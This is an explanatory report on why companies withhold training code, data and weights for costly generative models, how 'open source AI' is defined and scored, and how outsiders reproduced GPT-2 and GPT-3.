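# Why costly generative models are rarely released with their code, and how outsiders reproduce them

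## What labs withhold when they announce a model, and how often

A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text, images or other material and produces new material of the same kind. The companies that train the most expensive models usually announce them with a product, a demonstration or a paper, but withhold much of what went into them. They rarely publish the training code, which prepares the data and trains the model, and the reasons they give range from fear of misuse to competition.

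Since 2019, students, volunteers, rival companies and public consortia have tried to rebuild costly generative models from what their makers published. Their targets include OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, image generator DALL·E and video generator Sora; Google's image generator Imagen; Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules; and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. How far these attempts can get depends on which pieces the company published.

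### The pieces of a model

*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) divides each stage of training a large language model into code and data. In pre-training, the model learns grammar and general knowledge from trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from the open internet. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of good examples. The last stage, alignment, often uses people's preferences between the model's answers to make it follow instructions. A company can release the code and data for one stage and withhold them for another.

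Someone who has only the training data can see what the model could have learned, check whether the data contains benchmark questions, and train another model on it. Developers have trained several language models on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection that combines 22 smaller datasets. But two teams that train on the same text with different code will end up with different models.

Data-preparation code filters duplicates, spam and broken pages out of raw web text, sets the mix of sources and splits the text into tokens. An outsider who has this code but not the raw text can run it on a fresh crawl of the web and get a similar but not identical dataset. The rest of the training code builds the network, feeds it the data and adjusts it step by step. With it, an outsider can see exactly how the model was trained, look for bugs and, with enough computing power, train a model on other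 data.

Training code also needs its hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step changes the model) and the batch size (how much data goes into each step). A list of hyperparameters is useless by itself, but an outsider who has everything else has to guess the settings and pay for another training run, even if a small one, to test each guess.

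The weights are the numbers that the model learns in training, often billions of them. Anyone who can download both the weights and the code that runs the model (inference code) can use the model on their own machines, measure how it behaves, and fine-tune it for a new purpose. The cognitive scientist Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that an outsider can adapt such a model but can't rebuild it. Inference code can't run the model without the weights, but it shows the structure of the network and how the developers process inputs and outputs.

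Many companies also publish a paper or technical report. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases, defines a technical report as a document that explains a model's performance and use but may not give enough detail to replicate its results.

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists what an outsider would need to make an exact copy of a model: the training code, the dataset, the hyperparameters, the random numbers actually drawn during training, the versions of all the underlying software, and the hardware, down to the type of chip and how the chips connect. The random numbers are hard to determine because they depend partly on how the work happened to be spread across many machines. Hatta also lists the weights, and argues that releasing only the weights, only the code or only the data doesn't even let an outsider check that the weights came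 from the procedure the company described.

Exact copies are possible in principle. Hatta cites work by Chen and colleagues, who exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one by recording and replaying the sources of randomness. For large language models, the cost of retraining is an obstacle, and outsiders who rebuild one normally aim only for a model that does about as well on the same tests.

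Three different activities often go by the same name. Running a released model requires its weights and inference code but no training. A reimplementation is new code that outsiders write from a published description. Even if the code is correct, it may never produce a good model if nobody pays for the full training run. A reproduction is a new training run in which outsiders try to match a published model's results, using either a reimplementation or the developer's code. A company can also offer API access, which lets customers send requests to a model on its servers and see the outputs without receiving the weights.

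### Why "open source" is a disputed term

A model has open weights if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the company also releases the code and data. Companies and journalists often call such models open source, but the label is disputed because weights are more like a finished program than its source code. In ordinary software, programmers write source code and a computer turns it into the finished program, so anyone with the source can rebuild the program and change it.

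The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To do so, they need what the definition calls the preferred form for making modifications. For machine learning, this consists of the parameters, including the weights; the complete code for training and running the system, including the data-filtering code and training settings; and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Weights can be called open source only if the code and data information are released too.

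The *Model Openness Framework* sorts releases into three classes by how many of 17 components they include under open licences. The lowest class, Open Model, consists mainly of the final weights and some documentation. Open Tooling adds the training code. Open Science adds the datasets, the data-preparation code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The table compares these classes with the OSI's definition and its account of what an open-weights release leaves out.

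| Part | Open weights only, per the Open Source Initiative | OSI definition | Lowest framework class that requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Released | Required | Open Model |
| Description of the data | Partial or none | Required in full | Open Model (summary only) |
| Training code | Not shared | Required | Open Tooling |
| Training data | Not shared | Expected where legally shareable | Open Science |
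| Intermediate checkpoints | Withheld | Optional | Open Science |

The row on training data has drawn the most criticism. Hatta reports that the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, thinks a description of the data isn't enough, because an equivalent dataset isn't the original, so the definition doesn't ensure that others can reproduce the process that made the system. Some developers of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, object that most models the OSI would accept fail Debian's own rules, because nobody may redistribute the models' training data.

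The Open Source Initiative (OSI) defends its position partly on legal grounds. According to All Things Open, the OSI reasons that a duty to publish datasets could push developers into breaking copyright law, and would rule out any open-source system built on private material such as medical records. The OSI has since clarified that it expects developers to share all the data they legally can.

On the other hand, the weights are arguably already the preferred form for modifications, since a company that wants to change its own model usually fine-tunes the weights and rarely edits the data and trains again from scratch. The *Model Openness Framework* gives this view some support. It says that its lowest class, which includes no training code, has everything people need to study, modify and build on a model, though it concedes that this class isn't enough for full reproducibility. Weights therefore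 seem to give people much of what they need to adapt a model, but most of the work of reproducing it remains.

Reactions in October 2024 split roughly along those lines. Stella Biderman, executive director of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes language models, backed the definition, while Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* predicted friction with Meta over the rules on training data. Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open source in organisations, list Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite as non-compliant. Their examples of open source AI include EleutherAI's Pythia and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab.

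In August 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the "data recipe" that the OSI's 2024 definition asks for. The ten points that Mozilla prints beside this result come from the OSI's older definition for software, which covers matters such as redistribution and licence terms but not training data. A model could therefore meet all ten and still fall short of the 2024 definition. The sixteen don't represent every open model, since Mozilla also praises, in the report's introduction, a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

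Even a model with a permissive licence can be missing files, because the licence only covers what people may do with the files they receive. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry an OSI-approved licence, but adds that this doesn't make them open source AI.

Some researchers would rather measure how open a model is than classify it as open or closed. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026) describes a jointly developed framework that assesses data, code, weights and documentation separately. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, uses a similar approach to score openness out of 100. When the score launched in December 2025, the OLMo family ranked first with 89, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 got 67. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had open weights and a permissive licence,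 but OpenAI disclosed little else. Olmo 3, the latest OLMo generation at the time, is an example of a full release, in which the developer publishes weights, training code, data, settings and training logs together.

### How often the training code is missing

Of 95 notable models from 2025, 80 came without their training code, 4 came with open-source training code, and 11 had restricted, noncommercial or unknown access. These figures are from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical review by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source code as had none. By 2023 most had no public training code, and the gap has widened since.

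The report classes 45 of the 95 models as API releases, the most common type, so at least 35 of the 80 models without code reached users some other way or not at all. The second most common type was open weights with no restrictions on use.

"Notable" has a particular meaning here. Stanford takes its list from the research group Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page sets out the criteria. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these:

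- more than 5,000 citations (an Epoch AI dataset page still gives an older threshold of 1,000);
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark or comparable evidence;
- equivalent historical significance, or a judgement by Epoch's staff that it is as notable as the rest.

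Epoch's staff pick the models by hand, and less prominent ones can take months to enter the database. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and probably worse for fields such as audio. When a model family has many versions, Epoch prefers the one that used the most computing power. Stanford used a snapshot from February 12, 2026, and warns that its sample doesn't include every model. For comparison, the Open Source Initiative says Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, has over two million.

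The sample leans towards large, commercially important models, so the figure of 80 out of 95 applies to models of that kind. A model from 2025 has had little time to collect 5,000 citations, so the newest entries probably qualify mostly through cost, use or benchmark results, which favours big companies. Industry built 87 of the 95, and its share has grown steadily over the past decade. Some of the change since 2020 may therefore reflect who builds notable models rather than any one company becoming more secretive. Elsewhere in its report, Stanford HAI puts the share of notable industry models without training code at over 90%, which is consistent with the 80 if nearly all of them came from companies.

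Labs disclose their training data even less often. Among the leading models in Stanford's chart of openness scores, only two, K2 Think and Olmo 3 32B Think, earned any points for disclosing their pre-training data.

### A falling transparency score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do, and how people use them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used in training), how people use the finished models, and the effects of that use.

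The two scores behind that 18-point drop aren't fully comparable. The 2025 team rewrote the indicators and put more weight on how companies acquire data. It scored 13 companies, down from 14 in 2024, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In 2024 every scored company submitted its own report, and much of that year's rise came from facts that companies first made public in those reports. In 2025 several companies didn't submit reports, and the team compiled the information on six of them itself. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

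New entrants can't explain all of the decline, because six companies that both editions covered also lost points: Amazon 2, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The indicators changed between editions, so a company could lose points without withholding anything new. Better evidence comes from facts that a company used to publish and no longer does. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOPs), energy use and carbon emissions in 2024. It disclosed none of these in 2025 and was still among the top three.

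Companies that release their models' weights don't always score well. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release weights, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. IBM earned the highest score in the index's history, 95, with a model from the Granite family, which the OSPO Alliance had listed that January as failing the OSI's definition. A company can describe its work in great detail without releasing everything an outsider would need to repeat it.

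## GPT-2, withheld over fears of misuse and reproduced by students

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 and said it wouldn't release the full version because people might misuse it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, called this unusual because AI researchers were normally very open about sharing trained models. Within nine months, students at two universities had trained models of the same size, with very different results.

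### What OpenAI released and what it kept back

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI collected links from the forum Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users. It called the resulting dataset WebText. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model set records on several tests of language modelling without being trained for them, and could write a page or more of coherent text. About half of its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

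OpenAI published a technical paper, the inference code, and a much smaller version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters (later recounted as 124 million). It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model because it worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and fake or abusive posts.

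OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers were technically able to reproduce and open-source its results. It hoped only to limit how many organisations could do so at first, to give people more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure this was the right one.

In May 2019 OpenAI settled on a staged release, publishing increasingly large versions and looking for harm after each one. That month it released a model with 355 million parameters, reasoning that many groups could already train something as capable. It also published a large set of GPT-2's outputs and a sample of WebText, and shared the bigger models privately with research partners. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

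The November release included the weights. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who reproduced GPT-2, says in Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) that OpenAI never released the dataset or any of the training code. This made GPT-2 an open-weights model, and anyone who wanted to train it from scratch still had to work from the paper.

### The Brown University reproduction

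Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen were master's students at Brown with no experience in language modelling. They thought OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and set out to show that it wasn't. They and their colleagues published their model's weights and an account of their work, *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019), after OpenAI's August release, while the largest GPT-2 was still private.

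The students began with the dataset, which they called OpenWebText. They took every link with more than three upvotes from an existing archive of Reddit posts, then dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. One program extracted the text from the remaining pages, and another kept only the English. To remove near-copies, they broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and deleted documents that were too similar to others. They also removed documents shorter than 128 tokens, because very short documents tended to be less coherent.

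OpenAI's paper gave few details about cleaning, so the students couldn't tell whether their filters matched. After building their dataset, OpenWebText, they saw a sample of WebText that OpenAI had published, which showed at least one difference. Documents in the sample ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens, whereas OpenWebText had a higher minimum and no maximum.

The students adapted the training code from Grover, a GPT-2-style generator of news articles from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. They changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and left the hyperparameters almost unchanged, because Grover had been trained on a similar amount of text. They also reused the tokeniser that OpenAI had released with its small models.

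The students estimated the price of the cloud computing used for training at about $50,000. Google provided it through a research programme, so the students didn't pay for it. They noted that slower hardware would have been considerably cheaper.

Gokaslan and colleagues compared their model with GPT-2 by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next words, so lower is better. They report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tried. They contacted OpenAI's researchers several times to clarify how to run the tests but didn't get the details, so the comparison depends partly on their reading of the GPT-2 paper.

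They defended releasing the weights by arguing that many others could do what they had done, and that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text. The dataset, OpenWebText, turned out to matter more than the model. Brown University reports that it had about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023, making it the most downloaded dataset on Hugging Face, and that it helped Facebook develop the language model RoBERTa. By then, OpenAI had used RoBERTa as the basis of its own detector for GPT-2's text.

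### Connor Leahy's weaker copy

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had announced a 1.5-billion-parameter model in June 2019, before the Brown group. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes about 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May. He spent €600–800 on test runs and building the dataset. For the main run, Google lent him a large cluster of its TPU chips that was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. Leahy trained the model for around a week and said he would publish it on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

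His model matched GPT-2 in most technical details, but he had to guess what the paper left out. He didn't know how OpenAI had changed the learning rate over the run, or how it had used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. OpenAI's optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, needed more memory than he had, so he used a different one. He also had to guess how OpenAI joined separate documents, and chose to feed his model mostly longer texts.

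His first evaluation made the model look better than it was. He had let training text leak into the test text, and he later admitted that he hadn't understood the mathematics of some of his measures. The samples he had published came from a copy saved about halfway through training. OpenAI helped him redo the comparison, and he gives the corrected perplexities in his *Addendum*:

| Test text | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
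|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest one. He blamed its weakness on differences in the training setup and hyperparameters. He believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but he did not do so. He decided not to release the model, partly because someone could have used it as a head start on a better one.

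Both projects had free computing power and used text from pages linked on Reddit. The Brown students started from code and settings that had already produced a good large model, while Leahy worked out much of his setup himself. That probably explains much of the gap between their results, although nobody tested this by changing one thing at a time, and the two datasets also differed.

### Did the delay achieve anything?

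Academic reaction in February 2019 was largely negative, according to Howard. Some language researchers said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason to withhold it was to attract press coverage. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published essays on both sides. One asked OpenAI to open-source the model, and the other, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that AI research could only progress sustainably if developers considered how people might misuse their models. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had also staged the release of Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

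OpenAI argued in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that time between releases allowed it to study the risks. Some useful research did come out of those months. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. In a later survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. OpenAI says this small difference made it more willing to release the full model.

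The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detection system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no strong evidence that anyone had done it. It acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. The lack of evidence could mean that the delay worked, that the misuse was hidden, or that GPT-2 wasn't much use to spammers. The 774-million-parameter version had been public for months and was almost as convincing as the full model, which gives some support to the last explanation.

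The delay also depended on everyone else with a copy holding it back. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet none had publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover had also held back their largest models, and AI21 Labs had released only a small version of its text generator. The Brown students, however, released their copy. By the time OpenAI released the full model, even larger ones were already public. It said it had kept to its schedule mainly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

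AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown project as proof that a skilled bad actor with enough computing power could have done the same. That seems right for autumn 2019, but less so for February. The students relied on Grover, which its makers only revealed in May, and Leahy's results show how badly a copy could turn out without a proven method. The delay probably held back amateurs for several months, but it did little to stop well-funded groups, which could train their own models.

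Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave MIT Technology Review a different justification. He argued that if AI researchers were going to build far more powerful systems, they would need historical examples of how to handle risky research, and OpenAI was creating one. Others did follow the example. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access after an unflattering finding. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release. But when Stability AI tried it with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the weights leaked after 12 days.

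Clark, by then at the AI company Anthropic, discussed the decision again in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where people can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

### The falling price of GPT-2

The usual estimate of what OpenAI paid to train GPT-2 is $43,000, from Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found the company. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) multiplies 32 TPU chips by 168 hours by $8 per chip per hour. He took these inputs from a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page, so the figure isn't OpenAI's own, but it is close to the Brown students' $50,000.

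In July 2024 Karpathy used a program called llm.c to train a model of GPT-2's full size for $672. The run took 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) includes his caution that the evaluations weren't comprehensive. A price of $20 also circulated that year, but it was for the smallest GPT-2, as Willison (2024) makes clear in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*.

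One reader, StartledWatermelon, objected that the $672 figure excluded the cost of Karpathy's time. Karpathy had reproduced the model but not the research behind it, which took many experiments, and the reader guessed that the original staff costs were at least ten times the computing costs. The same objection applies to the even lower prices that followed.

The later figures come from Karpathy's next program, nanochat. The table uses his price of about $24 an hour for a machine with eight H100s.

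| Date | Training run | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat | 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| Early March 2026 | nanochat, new dataset | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| March 9, 2026 | nanochat, changes found by AI | 1.80 hours | $43 |

The 2026 runs are meant to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, not to recreate the model. CORE combines 22 tests, including school science questions. It rescales each test so that random guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1, then averages them. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. A nanochat model that beats this has a different internal design and has learned from different text, so it could still do worse than GPT-2 on a particular test. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, suzyahyah (2025) ran into this problem with a copy of the smallest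 GPT-2 trained on OpenWebText. It matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, but not on LAMBADA or WikiText.

CORE scores also vary by chance. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists seven runs of the same early-March setup, with scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677. The average was just above GPT-2's score, but three of the seven fell below it. The $73 run in January beat GPT-2 by only 0.002, much less than the spread among those seven runs. The evidence that nanochat beat GPT-2 was stronger by March 9, when five runs averaged 0.2690.

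The training cost fell almost 600-fold, from $43,000 to $73, or about 2.5-fold a year. By Karpathy's figures, the hardware became about 11 times cheaper per hour and the run about 55 times shorter. He credits faster chips, software that uses them better, improved training methods (including a new optimiser called Muon) and better data, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

The later records suggest how much data alone can matter. In early March, Karpathy switched from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, to an Nvidia dataset called ClimbMix, and the training time fell by about 27%. Two earlier changes, less precise arithmetic and larger batches, had each saved around 5%. He had tried several other datasets before ClimbMix, but all had made things worse.

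The changes behind the March 9 record came from an AI system that ran its own experiments on a smaller model. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI agents can do, cites this work as one example of AI contributing to AI research. According to RepoPilot, the record was 1.65 hours by March 14, which comes to about $40 at the same hourly price.

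## GPT-3, sold as a service and reproduced by volunteers, a rival and a public consortium

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, six months after it finished releasing GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI never published the weights, and customers could use the model only through the company's servers.

Three groups set out to give researchers a model like GPT-3 that they could run themselves: EleutherAI, then a loose group of volunteers; Meta, a rival company; and BigScience, an international consortium that trained its model on a French public supercomputer. Their largest models came out 20 to 25 months after GPT-3.

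### What OpenAI published and what it sold

Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI wrote a paper detailed enough for others to copy much of GPT-3's design. They listed the number and size of layers, the learning rate and the batch size for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions. They explained that larger models could usually take larger batches but needed lower learning rates, and that they measured random noise during training to help choose the batch size. They also gave the proportions of web pages, books and Wikipedia in the training text. During training, they repeated the sources they considered best.

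The company did not release the training code, the weights or the dataset. Outsiders knew most of the settings, but to reproduce GPT-3 they had to write their own code, collect comparable text and pay for the training run.

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for doing this instead of open-sourcing the models. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that hardly anyone except big companies could run them. And if people misused the API, OpenAI could cut off their access, which it couldn't do once the weights were public.

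Only the last of these resembles the case for withholding GPT-2. The commercial motive was new, and in September OpenAI (2020) also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. The argument about size had weakened by 2022, when Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) described software that could run an equally large model on 16 of Nvidia's older V100 chips. That was still a lot of hardware for a small business, but some university labs could obtain it.

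The API gave OpenAI much more control over GPT-3 than it had over GPT-2. Its staff reviewed each application before it went live and were wary of any that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts. They could also cut off customers who used the model for spam, harassment or disinformation. Academics could apply for access too, but OpenAI started with very few of them and had tens of thousands of applicants.

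Researchers with API access could study what GPT-3 wrote, but not what happened inside the network. They also had to trust OpenAI about which model they were using. EleutherAI later compared its own models with four on the API, whose sizes it had to infer because OpenAI hadn't confirmed them.

### EleutherAI's dataset and three models

EleutherAI started in mid-2020 as an online group that wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. One of its founders was Connor Leahy, whose copy of GPT-2 had performed far worse than the original.

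The volunteers first needed text to train on, so they built the Pile, without funding or a sponsor. They deliberately made it more varied than GPT-3's training data. Besides web pages, books and Wikipedia, it included scientific papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles, chat logs and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Removing duplicates from the web pages alone took several days of computing.

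They then released GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, in 2021, followed by GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. The cloud company CoreWeave provided the 96 Nvidia A100 chips used to train GPT-NeoX-20B.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they started from OpenAI's hyperparameters because searching for good ones at that size was impractical. They used the same batch size as the full GPT-3, about 3.15 million tokens. OpenAI hadn't trained a 20-billion-parameter model, so the team picked a learning rate between those of its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. They chose the weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, from their own smaller experiments.

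Even a published setting can be wrong. OpenAI's two learning rates were 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁵, so EleutherAI's should lie between them. Black and colleagues give it as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.97 × 10⁻⁴. Someone who copied the printed number would have trained with a rate ten times too low. EleutherAI had also released its training code, so readers could check the rate there.

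Black and colleagues also admit to a mistake in that code. Each layer applied two separate normalisation steps, which keep the numbers in the network within a sensible range, when the team had intended to share one. By the time they noticed, training was too far along to restart. Tests on small models suggested that the mistake made no difference.

Other departures from GPT-3 were deliberate. The team used a different method of encoding each token's position in the text, ran two parts of each layer in parallel to save time, and left out a more complicated type of layer that OpenAI had used. Most of these choices came from GPT-J, a public EleutherAI model with an almost identical design. But GPT-J had no standard paper, so the team described their model by comparison with GPT-3, which did have one, although OpenAI had kept the model itself private.

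GPT-NeoX-20B was not a full reproduction of GPT-3. It had about a ninth as many parameters, and Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models in 2022 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated that it took about 30% as much training compute. Black and colleagues compared it with smaller and larger GPT-3 models. GPT-NeoX-20B improved much more than GPT-3 models of similar size when the prompt included five worked examples. GPT-J showed the same pattern, which made the team suspect that the Pile was responsible. They couldn't test this, and they thought the difference in training data was the biggest unknown in any comparison with GPT-3.

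Money also limited the comparison, because the team had to pay OpenAI for every test of GPT-3. They tested it only without worked examples and used other researchers' results for its five-example scores on a set of exam-style questions. Megatron-11B had public weights, but the team had to leave it out because the code published with it didn't work.

EleutherAI released its model's weights, training code and data, along with a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps. Its model was the only one of the nine Cottier studied in detail whose developers had fully released the training data. Black and colleagues rejected OpenAI's argument about misuse. They thought that keeping weights private wouldn't stop misuse and mainly prevented researchers outside a few organisations from studying large models, including their safety.

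### OPT-175B and its logbook

Meta was the first to train a public counterpart to GPT-3 at full size. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe a family of models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, designed to roughly match OpenAI's. They argue that outside researchers couldn't properly investigate bias, toxicity and other faults without access to the models.

Meta took most of its model's design and hyperparameters from the GPT-3 paper and part of its training data from the Pile. The team found the Pile particularly full of duplicates, and dropped some sections that seemed to make a smaller model's training unstable. They added news, stories and Reddit conversations, bringing the total to about 180 billion tokens.

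Susan Zhang, who led the work, described the project at a workshop in December 2022. According to the unofficial minutes by Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, five engineers had about 1,000 chips for three months. They calculated that an uninterrupted run would take about 33 days, which left two months to prepare. They spent the first month on about ten false starts, trying settings from another project in their lab, moving towards GPT-3's, and often reversing a change after seeing its effect.

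The main run used 992 A100 chips and lasted about two months. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the run also restarted automatically 70 or more times.

Meta published the engineers' logbook, 114 pages of notes on what broke and what they tried next. In an entry quoted in the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, the team wrote, "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged" (a node is one machine in the cluster). At that price, a day without training cost $60,000, which helps explain why the engineers kept changing settings during the run instead of stopping to run controlled experiments.

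Other entries are terse reports of breakdowns, such as "Node failure at ~1950 steps" and "We need to swap out 68." These details are unrelated to how a language model works, and researchers would normally leave them out of a paper, but anyone planning a similar run would learn from them that they need spare machines, frequent checkpoints and someone on call. The log also records that the team had to discard some early experiments after finding a bug in the code that split calculations between chips. A paper reporting only the final settings would not have shown how much computing went into runs that taught the team nothing about those settings.

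The history of the learning rate is probably the most useful part for someone copying the model. Meta planned a peak rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice GPT-3's. During training, the model's errors repeatedly shot up and stayed high. At one point the engineers replaced their optimiser with a simpler one, found that the model soon stopped improving, and switched back. They then fell into a routine of returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate:

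| Run in Meta's log | New learning rate |
|---|---|
| 12.42 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, down from 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ to match GPT-3 |
| 12.44 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12.46 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12.51 | up to 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, then down to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12.53 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The engineers tried the higher rate, returned to the published one and then had to go even lower. GPT-3's setting was a good guide, but it didn't guarantee a stable run with different data, code and chips. No one can tell exactly which of Meta's changes helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers usually leave such changes out of papers because testing each one separately would cost too much. According to Teague, Zhang said at the workshop that the team had mostly decided what to try by debating it.

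### How close OPT-175B came to GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks, using OpenAI's prompts. Without worked examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on a few, including a set of difficult science questions. Both the OPT and GPT-3 models gave erratic results on three others, which had only 56 to 277 test questions each.

The averages look similar, but they leave out two tasks on which one family or the other had a suspiciously large advantage. GPT-3 scored higher on one of these, a reading test called MultiRC. But the team couldn't reproduce OpenAI's published score when they tested GPT-3 through the API, so at least some of the gap probably came from differences in testing method. For prompts with worked examples, the team calls the two families similar in the text but writes in a chart caption that OPT lags behind.

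The copy was better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech, but it was more likely to produce toxic text and showed slightly more stereotyping on one of two tests. The team blamed the unmoderated Reddit conversations in the model's training data. They chose not to try to reduce these problems because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3.

People who used both models often complained that OPT-175B was much worse in practice than its scores suggested. After hearing this, Cottier wrote that he probably shouldn't have counted OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3. The complaints aren't conclusive, because OpenAI had kept improving the models on its API, so some users may have been comparing OPT-175B with a better model than the 2020 version of GPT-3.

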